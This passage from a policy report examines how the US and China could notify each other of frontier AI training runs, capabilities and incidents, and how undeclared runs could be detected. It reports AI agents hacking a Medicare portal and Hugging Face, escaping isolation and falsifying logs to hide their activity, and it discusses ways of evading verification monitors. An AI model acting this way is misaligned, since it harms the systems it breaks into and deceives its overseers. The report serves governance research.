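The governments that notified each other about missiles and tank exercises owned the weapons, so officials writing the notices could ask the officers in charge. But companies do most frontier AI work. If a model like Heron escaped from a company in California, officials in Washington would hear of it only if the company told them, a victim complained or an intelligence service noticed. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

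### Ignorance and concealment

A government may send no notice because it is hiding frontier AI work, or because its companies haven't told it about the work. Only concealment gives a rival government reason to distrust the other notices it receives.

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice inferred that Albania knew about the mines in its waters. The court relied on evidence including Albania's close watch on the strait from the shore, not just the mines' location. An American official could more plausibly claim ignorance, because the federal government keeps no such watch over the servers where companies test their models.

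Better domestic reporting makes a government's plea of ignorance less believable. Suppose one country's AI agents break into 100 foreign networks. Developers notice 50 of the break-ins and tell their government about 20, and the government passes on 15. It conceals only five of the 85 it doesn't report, or about 6%. If a new law leads developers to report 40 and the government again passes on three-quarters, it sends 30 notices and conceals ten of the other 70, or about 14%. Its rivals receive twice as many warnings, but they also have more reason to suspect concealment when a break-in goes unreported.

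### What American developers must report

The federal government came closest to knowing enough to give advance notice under President Biden. His executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, to make companies report any planned or ongoing training of models above 10^26 operations. They also had to report safety test results and the location of any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. Heron would have met both thresholds, with 3 × 10^26 operations and 100,000 chips capable of 10^15 operations a second each. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports covering plans for the next six months, so the department could have learned of Heron before training began. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

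California now has the main reporting law in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These duties apply whether or not the developer has released the model.

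However, the law defines an incident narrowly. An event counts if stolen weights or loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury. It also counts if a catastrophic risk materialises, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. Finally, it counts if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Heron's break-in at the Chengdu hospital would probably not qualify unless the outage had injured a patient. The theft of an unreleased model's weights would not qualify until someone was hurt as a result.

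California also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the same office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Of the disclosures American law requires, these come closest to the information a government would need for a capability notice, because they cover models that outsiders have never seen. But they go to the state government. The office may forward incident reports to the federal government after weighing trade secrets and national security, and the clause that allows this doesn't mention the quarterly summaries.

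New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is faster and more flexible. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they conclude, or learn enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. The state may share the incident reports and the summaries on internal use with other government bodies. The incident reports go to a new office in the state's financial regulator, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, large developers must also file a statement with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. They renew it every two years or when the details change, so the state learns who is building models but gets little idea of when a run will start.

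Congress has considered moving such reports to the federal government. A bill introduced in June would require developers to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. It would cover stolen weights, attempts to resist shutdown, and evidence that a model can speed up AI development, even if nobody has been hurt. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state frontier safety laws with federal ones and also require incident reports. It was still in committee on 17 September, and its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

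For now, the federal government depends on companies to volunteer access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The order Trump signed in June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), builds on this approach. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that agencies must design a classified test of models' hacking skills. Developers of models that pass its threshold may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government cannot block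 a release.

The order's secrecy rules could also hinder a notice. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that federal testing comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. American officials might therefore know what a capability notice should contain but be unable to send it without the company's consent. Beijing could easily mistake their silence for deliberate concealment. CyberScoop also quotes David Sacks, who understood the order to cover only models with a large jump in cyber ability, such as Mythos.

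The White House accord of 29 September 2026 keeps information inside the six companies that signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies are to monitor their models' abilities during training and prevent unintended hacking, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. At each company, an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, then report to an independent committee of the board. Officials would learn of the findings only if the board chose to tell them. A separate order that day gave the government until 28 November to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", which the incident channel also needs.

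### What Chinese developers must report

China's main reporting duties apply to public AI services and to networks that suffer an incident. Neither duty clearly covers a model that its developer has not released.

China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion to assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese developer could train its own Heron and let 200 employees use it for six months without registering anything. The security assessment before a public launch would also reveal little about the model's ability to hack, because the national standard behind it deals mostly with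 content, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and infringement of people's rights.

China requires cybersecurity incidents to be reported much sooner than California does. Under national rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a sufficiently serious incident within an hour, and most other network operators within four. If the Chengdu hospital's outage qualified, the hospital would have had to report it by 09:30 UTC, three and a half hours before anyone at Heron's developer read the logs.

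But this duty falls on the operator whose network suffers the incident. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a hospital in California, the company's own systems might be working normally, and it is unclear whether the measures would require it to report anything. Beijing would learn within hours about foreign agents in Chinese hospitals, but it might not learn about Chinese agents abroad, which are the incidents it would have to report through the channel.

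China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks but gives developers no specific duty to report them. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 covers loss of control over AI but is only guidance. No published Chinese rule is known to require reports of training runs or of what unreleased models can do.

Beijing can probably find out more than the written rules suggest. The Communist Party has committees inside large private companies, and a 2017 law obliges organisations to support intelligence work. An official who suspected that Moonshot was training something unusual could ask, and the company would be unwise to refuse. Ignorance is therefore a less convincing excuse for Beijing than for Washington. It is still possible, because an official must know enough to ask, and a company cannot report a break-in it has not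 noticed.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian break-in of June 2026 went unnoticed for weeks. CCTV reported that it happened at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. But according to documents that the government gave parliament in November, the agent failed to get non-public data from the institute, then broke into a portal for Medicare statistics run by another agency, Services Australia. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

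| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
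| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the break-in |

OpenAI apparently didn't know about its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal for the first 54 days. It found the break-in while reviewing billions of agent runs, a review it had begun after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI then took 29 days to email Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this was "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Australia took another five days to get the email to its signals agency.

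Washington could have warned Canberra on about 12 August if OpenAI had told it at once. No public account suggests that OpenAI did, so Washington seems to have stayed silent because it didn't know. California's law probably didn't require a report, because nobody was hurt and the agent got around the portal's barriers, not OpenAI's. If the law had applied and OpenAI had discovered the break-in on 12 August, California's deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before the email. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August. Australian law may not have required a report either. Government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken the law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

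The documents also show how a company could disclose an incident before a government is ready. On 18 September, Australian officials read that OpenAI planned to publish some other incidents within six business days, and worried that it would announce the Medicare case before they were prepared. The agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A government preparing to notify a rival would need a similar agreement with the company, or the rival might first learn of the break-in from the press.

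### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and then moved to contain them. It told the public later that month. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from each other.

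Hugging Face is an American company, so Washington had no obvious duty to warn a foreign government. But developers in other countries use its site, and Washington could have sent them a technical warning on 16 July, or earlier if Hugging Face had told officials privately. That warning would have described the attack without naming its source. The earliest Washington could have sent a notice naming OpenAI was 20 July.

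The four days in between would have been the most dangerous if the victim had been Chinese. Suppose Beijing had asked on 17 July whether the attack was American. Officials could have checked with the intelligence agencies and the military and answered no in good faith. Three days later they would have had to admit that an American company's agents had done it, and Beijing would have had good reason to think the first answer was a lie. A safer reply would have been that no government agency was responsible and that officials were still asking the companies.

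California's reporting deadline would hardly have helped in this case. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents falsified logs to hide what they were doing. If they did so to deceive OpenAI, the attack might count as a critical safety incident, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, and the company disclosed the attack publicly before then.

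### The minimum for each kind of notice

Lee and Hedlin complain that companies in neither country supply the information a notice would need. They are right about advance notices, but for the other kinds, each government gets part of that information.

| Notice | What developers would have to tell their government | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The size, site and start date of a large run, before it begins | Had a federal rule until January 2025 | No known rule |
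| Capability notice | Results of tests for dangerous skills, including for models used only internally | Voluntary federal testing; risk summaries go to California | Security assessments before public launch, mostly about content |
| Incident notice | That their model has entered or harmed a foreign system, within about a day | State laws that miss most break-ins without injuries | Fast reports from victims, but no clear duty on the developer |

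The easiest step for Washington would be to restore the advance reports, because the thresholds and a draft rule already exist. To send capability notices, it would also need the right to share a short summary of the test results, and current confidentiality rules may prevent this. Beijing could extend its registration system to models that developers use internally, and add tests of whether models can hack or escape.

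A useful incident rule could simply require a developer that learns its model has entered a foreign system without permission to tell one named national office within 24 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. Under this rule, Washington could have warned Canberra by about 13 August, but not in June or July, because the 24 hours would begin only when the developer discovered the break-in. To shorten those 54 days, OpenAI would have had to search its agents' logs routinely instead of waiting until an attack on another company prompted a search.

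## How unreported AI work could be detected

Even if every developer reported its training runs to its own government, that government could hide them from its rival. The rival would have to detect them itself, either from outside the country or through inspections both sides had agreed to. Neither the United States nor China is likely to promise to report its training runs unless it thinks it could tell if the other cheated.

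Most research on this kind of checking, known as verification, assumes a treaty that limits AI. Checking a notice is somewhat easier because the checker only needs to learn that a large run took place and its rough size, not whether it was safe.

### What a rival can see from outside

Arms-control negotiators use the term "national technical means" for a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, which it can use without the rival's help. A large data centre is a good target for them because it uses a lot of electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that Colossus, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, needed 300 MW in March 2025, when it had about 200,000 chips. Half as many similar chips would need about 150 MW, as much as 125,000 American households.

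Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, reach the same figure by adding up the power drawn by each part. They calculate that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 70 MW, and that the servers and network switches around them bring the total to about 150 MW. The hypothetical model Heron trained on 100,000 chips of about this speed, so its data centre would be easy to notice.

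Nearly all that electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually sits outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers find AI data centres in satellite pictures by looking for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the units can remove, and use that to estimate the power and number of chips inside. For a Google building in Omaha, this gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects its estimate of the computing equipment's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. If it estimated 150 MW, the true figure would usually be between 107 and 210 MW, so a state could understate a site's power by a fifth and satellite pictures probably wouldn't reveal it.

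Smaller sites are easier to miss. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. It cites a program that recognised every data centre above that size in its sample of satellite images and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of chillers that hospitals and supermarkets have, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. However, the 10 MW limit comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

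A state that hid its work at the 10,000-chip scale would lose a lot of time. Heron took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and 10,000 of its chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so the run would take

(3 × 10^26) ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 7.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 868 days.

China is only about seven months behind the United States, so a model that took well over two years to train would probably be out of date before it was finished.

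A state might try to hide a full-size site instead. Teague and colleagues considered putting 100,000 chips on the seabed. Satellites probably couldn't detect the warm water from a depth of 35 metres, and an underwater microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to pick up the site. But the builders would need pressure vessels from a small number of large shipyards and one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay the power cable. They would also need to make constant repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days.

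Teague and colleagues think it would be easier to hide the chips underground or in what looks like an ordinary factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for underground sites with geophysical sensors that detect digging, and for disguised ones with infrared cameras that can pick out buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day.

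Electricity records are another clue, because a data centre's demand hardly falls at night. But the same is true of aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 MW. The United States would also need Chinese cooperation, or espionage, to see a Chinese utility's records.

Governments can also track AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which would be enough for ten sites the size of Heron's.

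Smugglers leave evidence such as invoices, shell companies and unhappy business partners. This may be how the US government came to claim that it knew whose chips had trained Kimi K3. It would have more trouble counting chips that Chinese factories make and sell in China.

### What the chips are doing

None of these signs shows what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulation and financial modelling can look the same as AI work in their power use. Even when Epoch AI has identified a site as an AI data centre, it sometimes can't tell which company is using it. If the operator moved 50,000 chips from answering customers' questions to training a new model, satellite images would probably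 show no change.

A rival can still use satellites to make a rough estimate of the largest training run a site could support. In 90 days, Heron's site could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the notice declared a run of 10^26, the rival would know that the site had capacity for about another 2 × 10^26 and could ask what it was for, though the true answer might well be serving customers.

Intercepted messages and human sources are more likely to reveal the purpose of a training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies start with the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden work, then look for payments for rented chips, unusual hiring and researchers who might talk. Secret work can also become apparent when scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had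 stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin in a letter that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

A released model can reveal a run that nobody declared. A common rule of thumb puts a run's compute at six operations for every parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model with 10^12 parameters, all of which it uses for every token. If the company trained it on 5 × 10^13 tokens, the run took

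6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The published weights show how many parameters the model has but not how many tokens it was trained on. Even if Beijing had promised to report every run above 10^26 FLOP, Washington couldn't tell from the weights whether this one should have been reported. With 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, the run would have taken only 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and no notice would have been due. A high test score doesn't prove that the run was large either, because the company might have copied some of the model's abilities from a competitor by distillation. All of this evidence also arrives only after the run is over.

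### How far to trust an alarm

An intelligence agency that combines these signs will sometimes raise a false alarm. Suppose American analysts think there is a 10% chance that China is carrying out a secret training run. Their methods detect 80% of such runs, but also raise a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no run.

Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve a secret run, and 80 of those would set off an alarm. The other 900 would produce 45 false alarms. Secret runs would therefore account for 80 of the 125 alarms, or 64%. Without an alarm, the chance of a secret run would fall to 20 in 875, or about 2%.

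The result depends heavily on the 10% starting figure, which is mostly guesswork. If the analysts had started at 1%, an alarm would raise the probability to only about 14%. An analyst who already distrusts China and one who doesn't could disagree in good faith about what the same picture shows.

A second alarm from an independent and equally reliable source would raise the chance of a secret run from 64% to about 97%. But different sources can be wrong for the same reason. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, could look like a training site in both a satellite picture and an electricity record. Deliberate concealment also makes the absence of an alarm less reassuring. If the analysts could detect only 30% of well-hidden runs, the chance of a secret run after no alarm would be nearly 8% instead of 2%.

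### Inspecting the chips

The rival needs some cooperation from the chips' owner to learn what the chips are doing. Much later work builds on the plan set out in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit mentions a requirement to report large training runs as one rule the plan could check, and suggests that such reports could build confidence between competitors.

The plan has three parts:

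1. Governments keep a directory of who owns every advanced AI chip, starting at the factory. Very few factories can make such chips, so inspectors can count them there.
2. At random moments, each chip saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory, along with a hash, the same kind of digital fingerprint that a sealed declaration uses.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. The owner must then show which training run produced each copy.

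Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because a large run uses thousands. Suppose 1% of a country's chips do undeclared work, and inspectors check 300 at random. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on an innocent chip. The chance that at least one lands on a guilty chip is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

If 1% of a country's chips are doing undeclared work, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. That chance is almost the same whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million, but it drops to 26% if only 0.1% of the chips are doing undeclared work. If inspectors recognise undeclared work only half the time when they see it, their chance in the 1% case falls from 95% to 78%. These checks also can't find chips that are missing from the directory inspectors choose from.

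Sampling would need fairly few checks to detect a run like Heron's. If the country had two million chips, Heron's 100,000 would be 5% of them, and checking 59 chips at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of Heron's.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the world would need. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year out of ten million worldwide. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, but Heron was 30 times as large as the run in this estimate. On Shavit's other assumptions, about 15 inspectors could look for runs of Heron's size.

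### Re-running part of the work

Once inspectors have found a copy of part of a model, they need to check whether the owner's account of it is true. They could repeat the whole training run, but this would cost as much as the original. Shavit proposes repeating small parts of it instead. Developers regularly save the whole model during training. An inspector chooses two consecutive saved versions, starts from the earlier one, feeds in the training data the developer says it used, and sees whether the result is close to the later version. The two versions won't match exactly, because small hardware differences change the result slightly.

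Suppose a developer divides its record of a run into 1,000 segments and has forged 30% of them. Inspectors who re-run ten segments at random have a 97% chance of choosing at least one forged segment, using about 1% of the original run's computation. If the developer has forged only 1% of the segments, that chance falls to about 10%.

The developer wouldn't want a foreign inspector to see its data and methods, so Shavit proposes running the test on a small group of computers that both sides trust and that have no internet connection. The developer loads its records onto them, and the inspector learns only whether the records passed. This would reduce the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which states refuse inspections because inspectors would see too much.

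Nobody has yet shown that this method would work against a government. Researchers have found ways to forge records that pass earlier versions of the test, and a government could spend more on a good forgery than the training originally cost. Many existing chips lack the security features that the plan requires. Chips also do other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to distinguish that work from training, so he would exempt some chips at first.

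### What is ready and what is still research

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check both that declared work is what the developer says it is and that there is no undeclared work at known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six fairly independent ways of doing this, called layers.

| Layer | How it would help | Readiness |
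|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign a record of what they have run | Some features exist, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices log the data that passes between chips | Still research |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors compare a chip's activity with the declared work | Still research |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report a secret run | Ready, but of uncertain effect |
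| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between employees' accounts | Ready, but of uncertain effect |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepts reveal hidden sites | Ready, but of uncertain effect |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build all six, but expect governments to be able to get around the technical ones until much more research is done. Security features in chips have a poor record. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 weaknesses in its and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices outside the chips are attractive because inspectors could add some of them to existing data centres.

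The newest work on sensors is promising but at an early stage. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. He trained a monitor to recognize the current when the chip was idle or answering requests, and to raise an alarm for anything else. He then tried to disguise AI training, for example by mixing short bursts of it with ordinary requests. The monitor caught all 188 of these bursts, usually within about three seconds.

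Earlier detectors had learned from examples of training, and some missed disguises they hadn't seen. Kimpson's monitor doesn't need examples of cheating, but it needs a recording that contains only permitted work. When he added a small amount of training to the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor failed to detect training that ran alongside ordinary requests. It still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only with undisguised training would have thought it was working.

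The experiment used one chip and a very small AI model. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on all of Heron's 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms unless thousands of chips raised them together, as they would in a large run, but Kimpson didn't test this.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The device sends the inspector a hash of everything that goes in or out, and the data centre keeps the originals. Later the inspector picks hashes at random, and a secure facility checks whether the data behind them matches the declared work. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least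 one.

The device would make it harder to send a secretly trained model out of a data centre over the cables, but it wouldn't prevent the training. It would also need guards to stop anyone from carrying the model out by hand. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

### What would escape

Even if all these methods worked, a state could still evade them, for example by splitting the work of one site with 100,000 chips across ten sites with 10,000 each, or 100 with 1,000. Communication between distant sites slows training, but Koopmanschap and Barten point to new training methods that need less of it.

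A developer could also rent chips in another country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies total each customer's computing use. The companies would need to compare their figures, because a customer could split a training run between several of them. Renting abroad also makes it unclear which country should send the notice. If a Chinese company trained a model in Thailand, the International Law Commission's draft articles would put the duty on Thailand, whose officials might know nothing about the model.

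Better algorithms will make detection harder even if nobody is trying to hide. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a model as good as Heron would take an eighth as much compute, or 3.75 × 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 chips could train it in about 109 days instead of 868. A site near the limit of what satellites can reliably find could then do work that once needed 100,000 chips. The governments could lower the threshold for notices, but inspectors would then have many more runs to look for.

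Further training of an existing model can be even smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP. A hundred of Heron's chips in a single container could reach that limit in 29 days. Further training can give a model new skills, such as hacking, and anyone can do it to a model whose weights are public.

Using a model for AI research may be the hardest activity to detect, because from outside it looks like serving ordinary customers. Kimpson's method can distinguish training from answering requests, but the current probably wouldn't show what a request was about. Inspectors would have to read the requests, which developers have strong reasons to keep secret.

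The events covered by capability and incident notices leave even less evidence for outsiders to find. Heron's test results might be a ten-page file on a company computer. A rival could eventually test a released model and ask why it had received no warning, but it couldn't easily tell when the developer had discovered the dangerous skill. A foreign hospital might notice if an AI agent broke into its computers, but if the agent escaped from its test environment and the developer stopped it before it reached anyone else, perhaps only a few employees would ever know. In these cases, a rival would probably have to depend on people for the information.

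### Whistleblowers and unequal openness

Employees can reveal information that satellites can't detect, such as a secret training run's purpose or a frightening test result. Scher and colleagues expect some people involved in secret work to report it because they are afraid of it. Baker and colleagues point out that whether such reporting exposes a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each of the 200 employees with access to Heron had an independent 1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one would talk is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If loyalty or fear reduced each employee's chance to 0.1%, the chance that at least one would talk would fall to about 18%.

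Whistleblowers are probably less likely to reveal unreported work in China than in the United States. Many employees of frontier companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and an American who is worried about a model can talk to a newspaper that Chinese officials also read. A Chinese engineer would have to get the story past censors and could face spying charges if it reached a foreign government. An American who gave a company's secrets directly to the Chinese government could also go to prison. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could pay whistleblowers, but acknowledge that this could look like paying citizens to betray their own countries.

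Outsiders can learn more about data centres in the United States than in China. American local governments often put data centre permits online, and these can show the number of generators and the size of future buildings. In China, the substations that help identify a data centre are often inside buildings. Epoch AI's database consists mostly of American sites, although Epoch is trying to cover more of the world. In November 2026, it estimated that the database included 45% of global AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30% to 78%.

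If the two governments exchanged identical notices, Beijing could check many American ones by reading permits and newspapers, while Washington would have to rely more on spies and satellites. The United States has some advantages, including its influence over the supply of advanced chips. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many models, which helps American analysts estimate how those models were trained. But these advantages may shrink as China makes more of its own chips and keeps its best models closed.

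The governments could reduce the imbalance by exchanging lists of every data centre above 10 MW, with its location and power capacity. They could check most of this with satellite images. American companies would lose little, since much of their information is already public, but China would give up more and might want something in return.

### After a discovery

A government that finds an undeclared training run may decide not to disclose it. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to reveal another state's nuclear violations but hold back because the evidence would show how they found them.

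Suppose an engineer at a Chinese laboratory tells the CIA about a secret training run. If Washington confronts Beijing with the start date and the number of chips, Chinese investigators can make a list of everyone who knew both. The engineer may go to prison, and Washington won't hear about the next run. If the evidence came from an intercepted message, Beijing can change its encryption. A commercial satellite picture is much easier to share because it doesn't expose a secret source, but it can't show that the chips were training a model.

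A state may know about a rival's secret work for years before making an accusation. In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second uranium enrichment plant, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly accused Iran of hiding it. American officials said they had known about the site for several years.

An international organisation can help detect unreported work if it can keep secrets. A state can tell the organisation's inspectors where to look, and they can then collect their own evidence without revealing the state's source. Carnegie and Carson found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also considers such sharing critical to arms control,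 despite the risks for intelligence agencies and inspectors. Sharing also gives the states with the best spies more influence over where inspectors go, which Beijing would probably dislike.

No such organisation exists for AI. If Washington used the incident channel to ask about a secret run, it would be giving its evidence directly to the government it suspected. Regular random inspections could partly conceal what Washington knew. If inspectors visited 20 data centres a month, they could add one after a tip, and Beijing would find it hard to tell which visit the tip had prompted.

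A state that detects unreported work also has to consider how others will react if it goes public. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken rules, because other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by it. If Washington announced that Beijing had hidden a training run, Congress might demand that American companies speed up and that the government stop sending its own notices. An administration that wanted to keep the exchange going might prefer to complain in private, as Washington and London first did about Soviet biological weapons.

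A state that suspects a secret run might also say nothing because it isn't sure. If its officials think a false accusation would do three times as much damage as ignoring a real secret run, they should speak up only if they are more than 75% sure. The single alarm that left analysts 64% sure wouldn't be enough, but a second independent one, which raised the figure to 97%, would be. If the second alarm came from the engineer, officials would still have to decide whether exposing the run was worth losing their source.

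If the evidence is already public, a government can report a rival's undeclared training run itself, much as WTO members use counter-notification to report measures that another member has failed to notify. It could list the site, the estimated power and the published model, and ask the rival to explain them.
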